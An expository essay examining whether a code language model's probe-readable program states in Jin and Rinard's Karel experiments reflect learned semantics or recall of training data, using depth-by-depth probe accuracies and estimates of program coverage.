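# Whether retrieval rather than generalisation explains semantic probing results in language models of code

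## What is in dispute when a probe finds meaning in a language model?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developers split a large body of writing into tokens (words, parts of words, symbols) and adjust the model's parameters until it gives a high probability, at each position, to the token that comes next. Some models are trained only on this task, called next-token prediction. Researchers have nevertheless found that they can read facts from the numbers such a model computes internally, including facts that the text never states. *Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) reports one such case. After a model was trained on the text of small programs, a simple classifier could use its internal numbers to recover the state a program had reached partway through its run. The dispute is over whether the model learned what the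 instructions do or only remembered outcomes from its training text.

### Hidden states and probes

A toy language might have three instructions, `negate`, `double` and `square`, each of which changes a single whole number. A line of training text might read `3 → 36: negate double square`, which gives a starting number, a final number and a program that turns the first into the second. A model trained on many such lines learns to continue `3 → 36:` with a program that turns 3 into 36. At every token, the model computes a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, and uses it to derive the probabilities for the next token. Jin and Rinard average their model's hidden state over its layers, which gives a list of 1,024 numbers.

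After `double`, the number is −6, though −6 appears nowhere in the line. A researcher can stop the model there, record its hidden state and label that state "negative". After doing this for thousands of other lines, labelling each state by the sign of its number, the researcher can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the hidden state. If the probe predicts the sign correctly on lines it was not trained on, the hidden state contains something from which the probe can work out the sign.

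*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes this more formally. A model f maps an input x to an output, and f_l(x) is its internal representation of x at layer l. The probe g maps f_l(x) to some property z. The model f is trained on one dataset, and g is trained and scored on another that has labels for z. Training the probe amounts to estimating the mutual information between the property and the representation, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

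A good score is therefore hard to interpret on its own. Belinkov asks what a reader should make of an accuracy of 87.8, which depends on what it is compared with, because probes recover a fair amount even from models with random weights. A good score also doesn't show that the model uses the property. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) in which probes could learn to predict a linguistic property even though it had the same value in every training example and so was useless for the model's own task.

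### What a program means

Programs suit this kind of study because their meaning is exact. A small-step semantics gives each instruction a rule that turns the program state before the instruction into the state after it. In Jin and Rinard's notation, state_i = exec(token_i, state_(i−1)), with state_0 as the input. Applying these rules in sequence produces a trace, the sequence of states a program passes through. For the toy program, the trace is 3, −3, −6, 36.

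This notion of meaning is finer than the more familiar one, which equates a program's meaning with the function it computes from inputs to outputs. The programs `negate square` and `square` compute the same function but have different traces. The difference matters for probing because the training text includes inputs and outputs but not the intermediate states. Jin and Rinard also give a practical reason for their choice, citing studies of novice programmers that link the ability to trace code to the ability to explain it.

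A full trace may contain more detail than a probe can reasonably predict. Abstract interpretation, a technique that Cousot and Cousot introduced in 1977, throws away detail while keeping the step-by-step structure. The standard example maps each integer to its sign, α(x) ∈ {−, 0, +}. For multiplication nothing goes wrong, because the sign of a product depends only on the signs of its factors:

α(x × y) = α(x) ×^α α(y),

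where ×^α is multiplication on signs. All three toy instructions are multiplications (by −1, by 2, by the number itself), so one can compute the sign trace +, −, −, + without knowing any magnitudes. Addition would break this. Both 5 + (−3) and 3 + (−5) add a positive number to a negative one, and the results have opposite signs. Jin and Rinard's programs steer a robot around a grid, and their abstraction keeps features such as the direction the robot faces.

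### The case against learning meaning from text

The experiments were a response to Bender and Koller (2020), who argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on form cannot, even in principle, learn meaning. They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as the relation between form and something outside language. For English, they take this to be communicative intent, so meaning is a set of pairs (e, i) of expressions and the intents they can evoke. The training text contains only the expressions, and Bender and Koller hold that no amount of text makes up for the missing intents.

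Bender and Koller's best-known illustration is an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands, learns from the statistics of the messages how one speaker tends to reply, and then takes that speaker's place. It manages small talk, but when the other speaker is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it has no idea what the words refer to. Bender and Koller write that it would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of stimulus and response to keep up the act indefinitely. In their account, a learner that lacks meaning falls back on stored pairs, which is why recall matters so much in the later argument about probes.

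Bender and Koller extend their argument to code, defining the meaning of a Java program as the function from its inputs to its outputs. They imagine training a model on all the well-formed Java on GitHub, with no sample inputs or outputs, and then asking it to execute a program. They concede that the test is ridiculous, but that is their point, because the text contains no information on how to run the code. They also cite experiments in which apparent understanding did not hold up under inspection. Niven and Kao (2019) found that BERT, an early language model from Google, did unreasonably well on a test of argument comprehension but fell to chance when they added examples that negated one piece of the original.

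Opinion on the general claim is divided. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Potts, Icard, Portelance and colleagues (2021) suggest that scepticism about future models may be premature. They find it far from obvious that such models could ever understand language, but know of no definitive reason why they could not. Jin and Rinard cite a survey of language-processing researchers by Michael and colleagues (2022), in which 51% agreed that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in a non-trivial sense.

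Bender and Koller allow one exception that applies to programs. Real code includes unit tests, short checks such as `x = 3; assert x == 3`, which pair code with results. They say a learner could conceivably get at the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developer has equipped it to identify and interpret them. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) formalised this exception in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. Their learner can query an oracle any number of times about whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. It must then assign each expression a representation, so that one can tell without error, from the representations alone, whether any two expressions are equal in any context. They call this emulation.

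Their positive theorem covers languages in which an expression has the same value wherever it validly occurs. The proof uses a procedure that goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until the oracle declares one equal to the target expression, then represents the expression by that string's position. The search stops at the same string for expressions with equal values, so they get the same number.

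Merrill and colleagues' negative theorem covers a family of languages in which values vary with context. Each program compares a number n with a hidden constant m, which may be any natural number or infinity, and the learner must decide whether `n < m` means the same as `True`. If m is infinite, the answer is "equal" for every n the learner asks about. But the answers would be the same if m were N + 1, where N is the largest n the learner asked about, and then the comparison would be false for every n above N, so no finite set of questions can establish that m is infinite. They conclude that assertions do not always carry enough signal, but state that they prove nothing about natural languages.

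Jin and Rinard say only that this result rests on strong assumptions that their setting does not satisfy. They do not list the assumptions, so the differences given here are inferred from the two papers. First, the impossibility proof needs an unbounded range of contexts. Merrill and colleagues note that if n is capped, a binary search finds m in about log n questions, and a robot with five instructions on an 8-by-8 grid has a bounded set of situations. Second, the oracle gives only yes-or-no answers about equality, whereas Jin and Rinard's training text includes the resulting grid in full. Third, emulation permits no errors, while a probe measures partial success. The theorem is therefore compatible with a good probing score. The positive theorem also settles little here, because it concerns an ideal machine with unlimited questions. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular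 network learns semantics from a finite amount of text.

A defender of Bender and Koller could also reply that Jin and Rinard put example inputs and outputs before every program, which makes their text much closer to code with unit tests than to bare code. Success on such text would not count against the claim about bare form. It would still count against the added condition, that a developer must equip the learner to interpret the tests, because Jin and Rinard's model was not equipped to do so and learned only to predict the next token. Jin and Rinard accordingly state their target as the view that such models can only repeat surface-level correlations and cannot assign meaning to text.

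### Three explanations of a successful probe

Suppose that a probe correctly reports "negative" after `negate double`. One explanation is that the model is recalling its training text, which may have contained the line `3 → −6: negate double`. The result printed in that line is also the state of the longer program after two instructions. A model that had stored the line could reproduce its result when given a program with the same beginning. In an appendix to the revised version of their paper, Jin and Rinard call this the retrieval hypothesis, which holds that the model's recall of training data accounts entirely for the probe's success.

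It is also possible that the probe itself computes the answer. The hidden state might hold only the starting number and the tokens so far, `3, negate, double`, and the probe might have learned to interpret them from thousands of labelled examples. Jin and Rinard call this the syntactic record hypothesis. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a related worry that, without grounding, a system's representations have meaning only for an external interpreter. A probe is such an interpreter, and researchers train it on the right answers.

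*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how much a probe can contribute by itself. It compared part-of-speech tagging with a control task on the same representations, in which each English word was assigned a random label, so a probe could succeed only by memorising the labels. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one. Adding a layer to the probe raised these scores to 97.3% and 92.8%, so the added flexibility helped memorisation far more than tagging.

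The remaining explanation is that the model has learned the semantics, meaning that it has inferred what `negate` and `double` do from many lines and computes the sign or the number as it goes, so the probe only has to read it out. Next-token prediction could plausibly favour this. If the target is 36 and the current number is −6, `square` reaches the target, and a model that tracks the current number is better placed to predict that token.

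These explanations can each be true of part of the result, and evidence against one may not count against another, so each needs its own test. A model can keep a record of the tokens in a program that was not in its training data, so showing that a program is new does not rule out the syntactic record hypothesis. A recalled state is a state under the real meaning of the instructions, so if a hidden state fits the real meanings better than invented ones, that is evidence against a bare list of tokens but not against recall.

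### What counts as retrieval

"Retrieval" has no fixed meaning in this literature. *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2026), which presents a benchmark of well-known algorithms, divides code generation into synthesis, retrieval and recitation. Synthesis is reasoning from a problem statement to a solution whose logic the model has not seen in that exact form. Recitation is replaying a stored token sequence nearly verbatim. Retrieval, as the paper uses the term, is reconstructing a correct implementation from knowledge in the model's weights, including code in forms the model has never seen verbatim. Synthesis fails on novel problems, retrieval fails when the surface form departs from the training data, and recitation fails as soon as the expected string is missing.

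Maveli and colleagues' middle category overlaps with what others call generalisation. If a model has seen an algorithm only in Python and writes it correctly in Rust, they can count this as retrieval, since the algorithm is familiar. But no stored example contains the Rust program, so the model also needs regularities about Rust that it learned from other code. They acknowledge that outputs alone cannot fully separate retrieval from synthesis. They also acknowledge that they cannot test their assumption that every model has seen every algorithm, because developers rarely disclose their training data in enough detail. Jin and Rinard, by contrast, know what is in their training text because they generated it.

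From here on, retrieval has the narrower sense of producing an answer by recalling stored training examples or their outcomes. This includes recitation but excludes much of what Maveli and colleagues call retrieval. Generalisation means applying a regularity learned from the training data to answer a case absent from that data. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, especially when labels are coarse. For example, a model that has stored `5 → −10: negate double` cannot recall −6 as the result of starting from 3, but if the label records only the sign, the model could reuse the stored minus sign and be right.

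Because Jin and Rinard's hypothesis includes the word "entirely", it is false if a probe can read even one class of program states that the model could not have recalled, at an accuracy that guessing and the probe's own learning do not explain. Jin and Rinard tried to obtain such states by training the model on text that contained no program shorter than six instructions. A model that disproved the hypothesis in this way could still rely on recall for a good part of what it does.

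## How was the Karel experiment done, and what did the probes find?

Jin and Rinard published two versions of their experiment, the first in 2023. For the second, *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2024), they rebuilt the training text to test the retrieval hypothesis, which they could not do with the first. This section describes the 2024 version, then the 2023 one.

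### The robot and the training text

Karel is a teaching language from Stanford, developed in the 1970s and named after the robot it controls. The robot stands on a grid of 8 by 8 squares and faces one of four directions. Some squares hold obstacles, and others hold markers that the robot can pick up or add to. Jin and Rinard removed the language's loops and conditionals, so every program runs straight from its first instruction to its last. Five instructions remain:

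- `move` takes the robot one square forward, or does nothing if an obstacle is in the way.
- `turnRight` and `turnLeft` rotate the robot by 90 degrees.
- `putMarker` and `pickMarker` add or remove one marker on the robot's own square, which can hold up to ten.

A program state is a whole grid, which Jin and Rinard turn into text by writing one token per square, row by row. The robot appears as an arrow pointing the way it faces, and the arrow hides any markers underneath it.

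The training text contains 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 instructions. For each program, Jin and Rinard generated five random grids and ran the program on each. An example in the text consists of the five pairs of starting and resulting grids, which form the specification, followed by the program. The specification takes up nearly all of the example, at 640 tokens or more.

Suppose the robot starts in column 3 of row 5, facing east, and the program is `move turnRight move putMarker turnLeft move`. If nothing blocks it, the robot moves to column 4, turns south, moves down to row 6, places a marker, turns east again and moves to column 5. The text shows only the grid before the first instruction and the grid after the last. It omits the five grids in between and doesn't explain what any instruction does.

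*Latent Causal Probing* (2024), a follow-up by the same two researchers, treats these missing grids as latent variables, meaning quantities that help explain how a text was produced but don't appear in it. Working them out would help a model predict the next instruction, just as tracking the current number would in the toy language.

### The model and its programs

The model has 350 million parameters and uses CodeGen, an architecture for language models that write code. Jin and Rinard started it from random weights, so its only training data was grids and robot programs. They trained it only on next-token prediction, for 2.5 billion tokens. This took about 76,000 batches, close to six passes over the text, and eight days on a single graphics processor.

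Sources disagree on the number of training examples. *Latent Causal Probing* gives one million, and the MIT News article *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve* (2024) gives "over 1 million". But 500,000 is more likely, because at 640 or more tokens per specification, six passes over a million examples would take at least 3.8 billion tokens, well above the 2.5 billion that Jin and Rinard report.

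Jin and Rinard tested the model on 10,000 new specifications made from random programs of 1 to 10 instructions. For each specification, the model wrote a program by choosing the most probable token at each step (greedy decoding). A program counted as correct if it turned all five inputs into their outputs, even if it differed from the original random program. Such differences are common because many programs are equivalent. For example, `turnRight move turnLeft move` and `move turnRight move turnLeft` both take the robot one square forward and one to the right, as long as there are no obstacles.

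By the end of training, 92.4% of the model's programs were correct, which Jin and Rinard call its generative accuracy. On specifications made in the same way as the training text, the model's programs were also shorter on average than the training programs. Random programs can be shortened because they contain wasted steps, such as a right turn followed immediately by a left turn. Jin and Rinard acknowledge that greedy decoding may explain part of the difference in length, but the model's programs became more accurate even as their lengths diverged from those in the training text.

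### How the probes worked

To see what the model computed while it wrote, Jin and Rinard built what they call a trace dataset. For each instruction that the model wrote, they saved its hidden state, averaged over the layers, and ran the program up to that point to get the matching program state. In order, the steps for instruction i are:

1. The model computes hidden state h_i from the specification and the instructions it has already written.
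2. token_i is the most probable next token given h_i.
3. state_i = exec(token_i, state_(i−1)).

The probe has to predict state_i from h_i. Jin and Rinard call state_i the current state, which is slightly misleading because it results from an instruction that the model has not yet written when it computes h_i. The probe can predict state_i correctly only if h_i carries information about what the model is about to write as well as where the robot is. The latest state that depends only on instructions already in the text is state_(i−1).

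A full grid would be a lot to predict, so the probes predict three features of it: the direction the robot faces, its position, and whether there is an obstacle directly in front of it. Direction depends only on the starting direction and the turns. Tracking the position also requires knowing which way the robot was facing at each `move` and whether something blocked it. The obstacle feature depends on the position, the direction and the map.

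Semantic content is measured as the geometric mean of the three accuracies, which is the cube root of their product. For example, accuracies of 50%, 70% and 75% give a score of 64.0, while their ordinary average is 65. The natural baseline is above zero because even guesses are sometimes right.

Jin and Rinard trained three kinds of probe, each on 100,000 traces. The linear probe can only form weighted sums of the 1,024 numbers in the averaged hidden state. The one-layer probe first passes them through a layer of 256 artificial neurons, and the two-layer probe adds another layer of 1,024. The extra layers can find information that the model stores in a more complicated form, but they also increase the risk that the probe learns the task itself, which Hewitt and Liang demonstrated with their control task.

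### What the probes recovered

For the current state at the end of training, semantic content was 63.2 with the linear probe, 79.1 with the one-layer probe and 82.3 with the two-layer probe. Jin and Rinard also trained probes to predict earlier and later states from the same hidden state:

| Program state to predict | Linear | One-layer | Two-layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two instructions back | 64.2 | 82.8 | 85.4 |
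| One instruction back | 64.4 | 83.6 | 85.6 |
| Current | 63.2 | 79.1 | 82.3 |
| One instruction ahead | 61.1 | 75.1 | 79.2 |
| Two instructions ahead | 60.1 | 72.5 | 77.3 |

All three probes do best one instruction back, at the last state that the written instructions fully determine. Scores drop when the answer also depends on the next token, by 4.5 points for the one-layer probe and 3.3 for the two-layer probe. The choice of probe makes a bigger difference than the choice of state. For the current state, the one-layer probe scores 15.9 points higher than the linear probe, and the two-layer probe scores another 3.2 points higher. A linear probe of the averaged hidden state therefore misses much of what the other two recover.

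The probes' scores fall slowly for later states, which might mean that the model has partly determined its next instructions before writing them. A simpler explanation is that many instructions leave most features unchanged, so a probe with information only about the current state could do fairly well by predicting no change. Jin and Rinard used this prediction as their baseline, which they note is the best possible without information about the future. The baseline's accuracy fell faster than the probes' for states further ahead. Two instructions ahead, the two-layer probe was more accurate than the baseline, the only case in which they claim a probe beat it in absolute terms. They conclude that the hidden states contain information about what the model is going to write.

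In a further experiment, Jin and Rinard had the model process the random program behind each specification instead of its own, so the model no longer chose the next instruction. By the end of training, all the scores were lower than with the model's own programs, and the gap was especially large for current and future states. This supports the reading that part of the probes' success comes from the model's plans, because the next instruction of a random program is partly a matter of chance and cannot be fully predicted from any hidden state.

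### How the scores changed during training

Jin and Rinard repeated the probing at intervals during training and distinguished three phases. In the first, which they call babbling, the model's output is repetitive, with few distinct programs. In the second, the model learns syntax and, as Jin told MIT News, writes instructions that look like real solutions but do not work. In the third, its programs increasingly meet the specification.

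Semantic content already looks high during babbling, an early phase of training, so a high value alone may not show that the model has learned what programs mean. The traces come from programs that the model writes, and if it writes only a few different ones, a probe can learn what each of them does. Jin and Rinard give this explanation themselves, and they calculate their correlations over only the second half of training, which excludes the early phase.

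Over that second half, semantic content and generative accuracy rose together. For the current state, a straight line fitted to the snapshots has an R² (the share of variation it explains) of 90.4% with the linear probe, 88.6% with the one-layer probe and 82.1% with the two-layer probe. Across all five states and all three probes, R² ranges from 75.5% to 92.3%, and Jin and Rinard report that all these correlations are statistically significant.

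The significance tests deserve less weight than such low p-values would normally carry. Each regression appears to use only nine snapshots, because in a regression of this kind nine is the only number of observations that fits a reported pair such as R² = 75.5% and p = 0.002. A standard test also assumes that observations are independent, but the snapshots are all of the same network at different points in training. Any two quantities that improve steadily during training will correlate strongly across snapshots, even if they are unrelated.

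Even a better-established correlation would not show that the model relies on the program states that the probes recover. Rinard calls this an open question in MIT News. He says that the results are consistent with the model using such states to solve the task, but that the experiments were not designed to test whether it does.

### One trained model

All of these results come from a single training run. A run with different initial random weights might pass through the phases at other times or end with other scores, and several more runs would be needed to measure the variation. *Latent Causal Probing* reports the same architecture, number of training tokens and 92.4% generative accuracy, so Jin and Rinard seem to have put new probes on the model they already had rather than trained another.

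The closest thing to an outside replication is *Future Token Prediction* (Walker, 2024), which rebuilt the programming task to test a different training method. Walker generated a million programs of 6 to 10 instructions, again with five pairs of grids each, and tested on 10,000 programs of 1 to 10 instructions. One model was an ordinary next-token predictor with about 92 million parameters, and the other, which learned to predict the next eight tokens at each position, wrote correct programs more often. Walker did not probe either model for program states, so his work shows that others can set up the task but does not replicate the probing results.

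Jin also names two limits of a different kind in MIT News, the very simple programming language and the relatively small model.

### What changed from the first version

In the first version, from May 2023, Jin and Rinard trained a model of the same architecture and size on one million programs of 1 to 8 instructions. Their generator favoured short programs, so the average length was about 2.5 instructions and half the programs had just one. They drew the 5,000 test specifications in the same way. They used only a linear probe, and it predicted only direction, separately for each of the five inputs.

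The earlier results looked stronger than those of 2024. Generative accuracy reached 96.4%. Probe accuracy began at 25%, the rate for random guesses among four directions, and rose closely with generative accuracy (R² = 0.968 over the whole run). The two sets of figures are not comparable, because the earlier experiment used shorter programs and gave the probe an easier target.

Jin and Rinard also compared the probes for future directions with the best possible predictions from the true current direction. Three of the five instructions do not affect direction, so predicting "no change" should be right about 60% of the time one instruction ahead. The best possible predictions, fitted to the test data itself, were right 62.2% of the time one instruction ahead and 40.7% two ahead. When the probe for the current direction was right, the probes for later directions scored 68.4% and 61.0%. The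 20-point advantage two instructions ahead is hard to explain by the direction staying the same, but it could still come partly from the specification, which shows the direction the robot must end up facing.

The model also learned something from the grids. It predicted each of the five output grids in a specification more easily than the one before, which makes sense if the earlier pairs narrowed down the possible programs. The programs it wrote averaged about 1.6 instructions, compared with 2.5 in the training text. It never wrote a program of exactly three instructions. Where three would have been enough, it added a `putMarker`, which didn't change the visible output because the robot's arrow hides the marker.

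None of this could rule out recall, because the training text was full of short programs. The five possible one-instruction programs made up about half of the million training examples, so each occurred roughly 100,000 times. The third column below gives estimates for other lengths, which are not in the paper. They are based on the test set, whose mix of lengths Jin and Rinard describe as nearly identical to that of the training text. Each estimate scales the test count up to a million and divides it by the number of possible programs of that length, which is 5 for one instruction, 25 for two, and so on.

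| Instructions | Test specifications | Estimated training examples per possible program | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,551 | 102,000 | 100.0% |
| 2 | 623 | 5,000 | 99.7% |
| 3 | 301 | 480 | 99.2% |
| 4 | 638 | 200 | 98.9% |
| 5 | 457 | 29 | 96.4% |
| 6 | 239 | 3 | 94.6% |
| 7 | 159 | 0.4 | 92.7% |
| 8 | 32 | 0.02 | 85.6% |

(The accuracies in the last column average 98.9% when weighted by the number of specifications, which does not match the overall 96.4%. The reason for the discrepancy is unclear.)

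When this model writes a program of four instructions, the state after the first instruction is the outcome of a one-instruction program, the state after the second is the outcome of a two-instruction program, and so on. The model had seen each of these shorter programs about 200 times or more, with the resulting grids printed in full. The starting grids would usually have been different, but this makes little difference to the robot's direction, which does not depend on obstacles or position. A model that remembered how each short sequence turned the robot could have supplied every direction the probe was meant to predict.

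Accuracy falls as programs become rarer in the training text, but this doesn't necessarily indicate recall, because the rarer programs are also longer, and longer programs are harder whatever method the model uses. The model solved 92.7% of the specifications at seven instructions, even though most possible programs of that length never occurred in the training text. This is only weak evidence against recall, because a shorter, more familiar program sometimes meets the same specification.

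For the 2024 version, Jin and Rinard removed the short programs, so the training text no longer gave the outcome of any sequence of one to five instructions. They also added position and obstacles to the features, and both depend on the particular grid. The probes could still read the states for sequences of those lengths from the model.

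## Why do programs shorter than any in the training data matter?

Jin and Rinard illustrate the retrieval hypothesis with the program `turnRight move turnLeft`. If `turnRight move` had itself been a training program, the model could have recalled where the robot is after those two instructions. About one in 25 of the 500,000 training programs, or 20,000, should begin with `turnRight move`, but each continues for at least four more instructions, and the training text shows only where the robot is at the end of the program.

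### The argument from unseen depths

The depth of a program state is the number of instructions that the robot has carried out before reaching it. With that term, the argument runs as follows:

1. The training text gives results only for complete programs.
2. Every complete program in it has at least six instructions.
3. The text therefore never gives the result of a sequence of one to five instructions, and a model cannot recall a result that it never saw.
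4. Probes nevertheless predict the states at depths 1 to 5 with an accuracy that guessing does not explain.
5. So recall of training data does not account for all of the semantic content.

The argument applies equally to long and short programs because it is about states. A program of ten instructions passes through five states at these unseen depths. Even if the training text contained that exact program, it included only the starting grid and the state at depth 10, not the states in between.

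Steps 1 and 2 describe how Jin and Rinard generated the training text. Their paper *Latent Causal Probing* gives the lengths as 5 to 9 at one point, but this looks like a slip because it gives them as 6 to 10 elsewhere. Even if 5 to 9 were correct, the argument would still work for depths 1 to 4.

The later steps are more open to challenge. Step 3 assumes the model needs the result of that exact sequence, but some longer programs have the same effect as a short one. Step 4 depends on how often a guess would be right, and on whether the probe reads the answer or computes it itself.

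### Accuracy at each depth

The table gives each probe's accuracy, in per cent, for the current state at the end of training. It stops at depth 8 because deeper states each make up less than 1% of the data.

| Depth | Direction: linear | Direction: one-layer | Direction: two-layer | Position: linear | Position: one-layer | Position: two-layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unseen) | 46.7 | 76.7 | 89.1 | 85.0 | 92.9 | 93.3 |
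| 2 (unseen) | 47.9 | 76.4 | 87.3 | 71.3 | 85.2 | 85.7 |
| 3 (unseen) | 49.8 | 76.7 | 86.8 | 64.0 | 80.1 | 80.3 |
| 4 (unseen) | 50.5 | 78.8 | 87.3 | 61.4 | 76.9 | 77.3 |
| 5 (unseen) | 51.5 | 79.7 | 87.1 | 60.1 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| 6 | 59.9 | 82.1 | 87.6 | 60.9 | 73.7 | 73.6 |
| 7 | 59.2 | 79.1 | 84.3 | 58.8 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 8 | 51.7 | 69.8 | 75.0 | 57.1 | 62.2 | 62.9 |

The accuracy for obstacles hardly depends on depth. It stays between 73.0% and 76.0% with the linear probe, and between 78.2% and 80.5% with the two-layer probe.

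No column shows the pattern that recall alone would produce, which is accuracy at chance through depth 5 and a jump at depth 6. Combining the three features of the two-layer probe into a semantic content score gives 87.1 at depth 1, 80.6 at depth 5, 80.4 at depth 6 and 72.3 at depth 8. These four scores are calculated from the published accuracies. The probe does at least as well up to depth 5, where the model could not have seen the result, as it does from depth 6, where it could have.

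The high scores at depth 1 are not very impressive, because after one instruction the robot is at most one square from where it started, and the prompt includes the starting grid. Depth 5 is a better test because the robot has had more chance to move and turn.

### The jump at depth 6

One feature, direction, shows something like the expected jump. The linear probe's accuracy rises from 51.5% to 59.9% between depths 5 and 6, after gaining only 4.8 points in total over the previous four steps. The one-layer probe gains 2.4 points between the same depths and then declines, so it also peaks at depth 6. Jin and Rinard take these peaks as a sign that the model retrieves some of its answers.

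Position shows no such peak. Accuracy falls at every step with the one-layer and two-layer probes, and with the linear probe it rises by just 0.8 points at depth 6. One would expect this difference from retrieval, because direction is much easier to look up than position. Only turns affect direction, so each program has one fixed effect on it, such as a quarter turn to the right. A model that has stored this effect can apply it to any grid.

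The robot's position depends on far more, because there are up to 256 starting placements (64 squares and four directions) and the obstacles can be arranged in a huge number of ways for each. A model that has stored how a program ended on one grid usually can't reuse that answer on another unless it also computes the effect of the obstacles.

The peak could also have causes other than retrieval. Depth 6 is the first point at which a training program can end. From there on, the model has to predict whether to stop, which it can do by comparing the robot's current situation with the target grid. It may therefore represent the direction in a form that a simple probe can read more easily. Some states at depth 6 are also the last state of the model's program, and if that program is correct, the specification contains the answer. Jin and Rinard test neither possibility, but position shows no similar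 jump, which is some evidence against both.

The two-layer probe gains only half a point for direction at depth 6. Jin and Rinard suggest that the model stores retrieved answers in a simple form, which helps a simple probe, and stores the results of its own tracing in a more complicated form that only the more flexible probes can read. A probe that can read the traced answer would therefore gain little from the retrieved one.

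That would explain the numbers. This probe's accuracy also barely changes between depths 5 and 6, even though the model goes from having seen none of the results to having seen nearly all of them, and that is good evidence on its own. The extra instruction at depth 6 could have hidden a benefit from recall by making the task harder, but the probe's accuracy for direction is almost level from depth 2 to depth 5, so one more instruction should lower it very little.

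The two-layer probe gives the clearest evidence against retrieval, but its results are also the ones that could most easily be explained by the syntactic record hypothesis. If the probe had learned to add up the turns itself, its accuracy wouldn't jump at depth 6 either.

### How much could the model have looked up?

At depths 6 and above, the model has seen the state after a given sequence of instructions, say seven of them, only if those instructions formed a complete training program. Jin and Rinard do not say how often this happened, but it is easy to estimate.

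There are 5^L possible programs of L instructions. In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard write that they sampled program lengths uniformly from 6 to 10, so a text of 500,000 programs has about 100,000 of each length. If we draw N programs at random from M equally likely ones, each occurs N/M times on average, and the share that occurs at least once is about 1 − e^(−N/M). For six instructions, M is 15,625 and each program occurs 6.4 times on average. The last two columns repeat the calculation for one million training programs, the number given in *Latent Causal Probing*.

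| Instructions | Possible programs | Average occurrences (500,000) | Share seen (500,000) | Average occurrences (1 million) | Share seen (1 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15,625 | 6.4 | 99.8% | 12.8 | over 99.9% |
| 7 | 78,125 | 1.3 | 72% | 2.6 | 92% |
| 8 | 390,625 | 0.26 | 23% | 0.51 | 40% |
| 9 | 1,953,125 | 0.05 | 5% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.02 | 2% |

The calculation assumes that all five instructions are equally likely, and a figure from the test data supports this. Jin and Rinard report 6,473 different programs among their 10,000 test specifications, which they made from programs of 1 to 10 instructions. If the instructions are equally likely, drawing 1,000 programs of each length at random should give about 6,470 different programs.

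So the training text included the result of practically every six-instruction sequence, but of only about a quarter of the eight-instruction ones. *Latent Causal Probing* assumes that it included all combinations of instructions. This is true for six instructions but not for eight or more, whichever size of training text is correct. Repeated passes through the text added no new programs.

By the same estimates, a typical six-instruction program occurs 6.4 times with five starting grids each, for a total of 32 grids, or about eight for each starting direction. A model could therefore learn a lookup table of the final direction for every program and starting direction, without ever combining two instructions. But 32 grids cannot cover the robot's 256 possible placements, let alone the arrangements of obstacles.

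The model could store the programs without difficulty, since it has 350 million parameters and the whole training text contains about four million instructions. There is some evidence, though, that it did not memorise its examples word for word. If it had, it would have predicted the programs in the training text almost perfectly. In the 2023 version, its perplexity on those programs (a measure of how badly it predicts them) stayed high throughout training, and Jin and Rinard report that the 2024 model also fits its training text poorly. This counts against the model having memorised which program followed which specification, but it could still have stored something smaller, such as the total turn of each program.

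### Why accuracy falls after depth 6

The two-layer probe's accuracy for direction barely changes until depth 6, then drops by 12.6 points between depths 6 and 8. Over the same range, the share of sequences that the model had seen falls from nearly all to about a quarter. Accuracy could be dropping because the model can recall fewer of the sequences, but the overlap between the two drops doesn't establish that on its own.

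This works quite well for the linear probe. Suppose the probe is right 60% of the time when the model has seen the result of the sequence, and 50% of the time when it has not. With 500,000 training programs, its accuracy should be 50% at depth 5, 60% at depth 6, 57% at depth 7 and 52% at depth 8. The actual figures are 51.5%, 59.9%, 59.2% and 51.7%. The fit is rough, and two of the inputs were chosen to suit these four numbers from a single model, but it matches both the rise and the fall in accuracy.

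Losing access to recall cannot explain most of the decline in the other two probes' accuracy. At worst, it would return the model to its depth-5 level, when it had seen no results. But at depth 8, the one-layer probe falls to 69.8%, about 10 points below its accuracy at depth 5, and the two-layer probe falls to 75.0%, about 12 points below.

Jin and Rinard attribute the decline in the results for position to compounding error. A model that traces a program step by step can make a mistake at any step, and each mistake carries over to later states. The decline from depth 1 onwards is compatible with this, although a guess that the robot has stayed near its starting square would also get worse with every move. Compounding error does not explain the change of pace, because errors that build up at a steady rate should not suddenly speed up after depth 6. With the two-layer probe, the losses for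 position shrink from 7.6 points per instruction at the start to 1.3 points at depth 6, then grow to more than 5 points at each of the next two depths. Direction shows hardly any loss until depth 6.

The drop in accuracy could simply reflect which programs reach these depths and how few do. The model tends to find short solutions, so it writes an eighth instruction mainly when the specification is difficult or it has made a mistake. States at depth 8 are also rare, so the probe has fewer examples to learn from. Neither effect has been measured, but both would reduce accuracy for direction and position together, which matches the pattern in the table.

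Depth 7 allows a direct test of retrieval. About 72% of the possible seven-instruction sequences occur as training programs, and chance alone decides which ones. Comparing the probes' accuracy on sequences that do and do not occur would show how much it helps to have seen the result, with depth held constant. This would measure the contribution of retrieval much better than comparing accuracy across depths, where difficulty also changes. Jin and Rinard have the full training text and could sort the states they already recorded into these two groups, but they do not report such a comparison.

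### The comparison with random programs

Jin and Rinard also had the model process the random programs used to generate the specifications, instead of writing its own, and it scored lower on the random programs. They argue that a model relying on retrieval should have scored higher on them, because they are closer to what it saw in training.

This adds little, because Jin and Rinard attribute the lower scores for current and future states to the element of chance in a random program. That chance would lower the scores whether or not the model retrieves anything.

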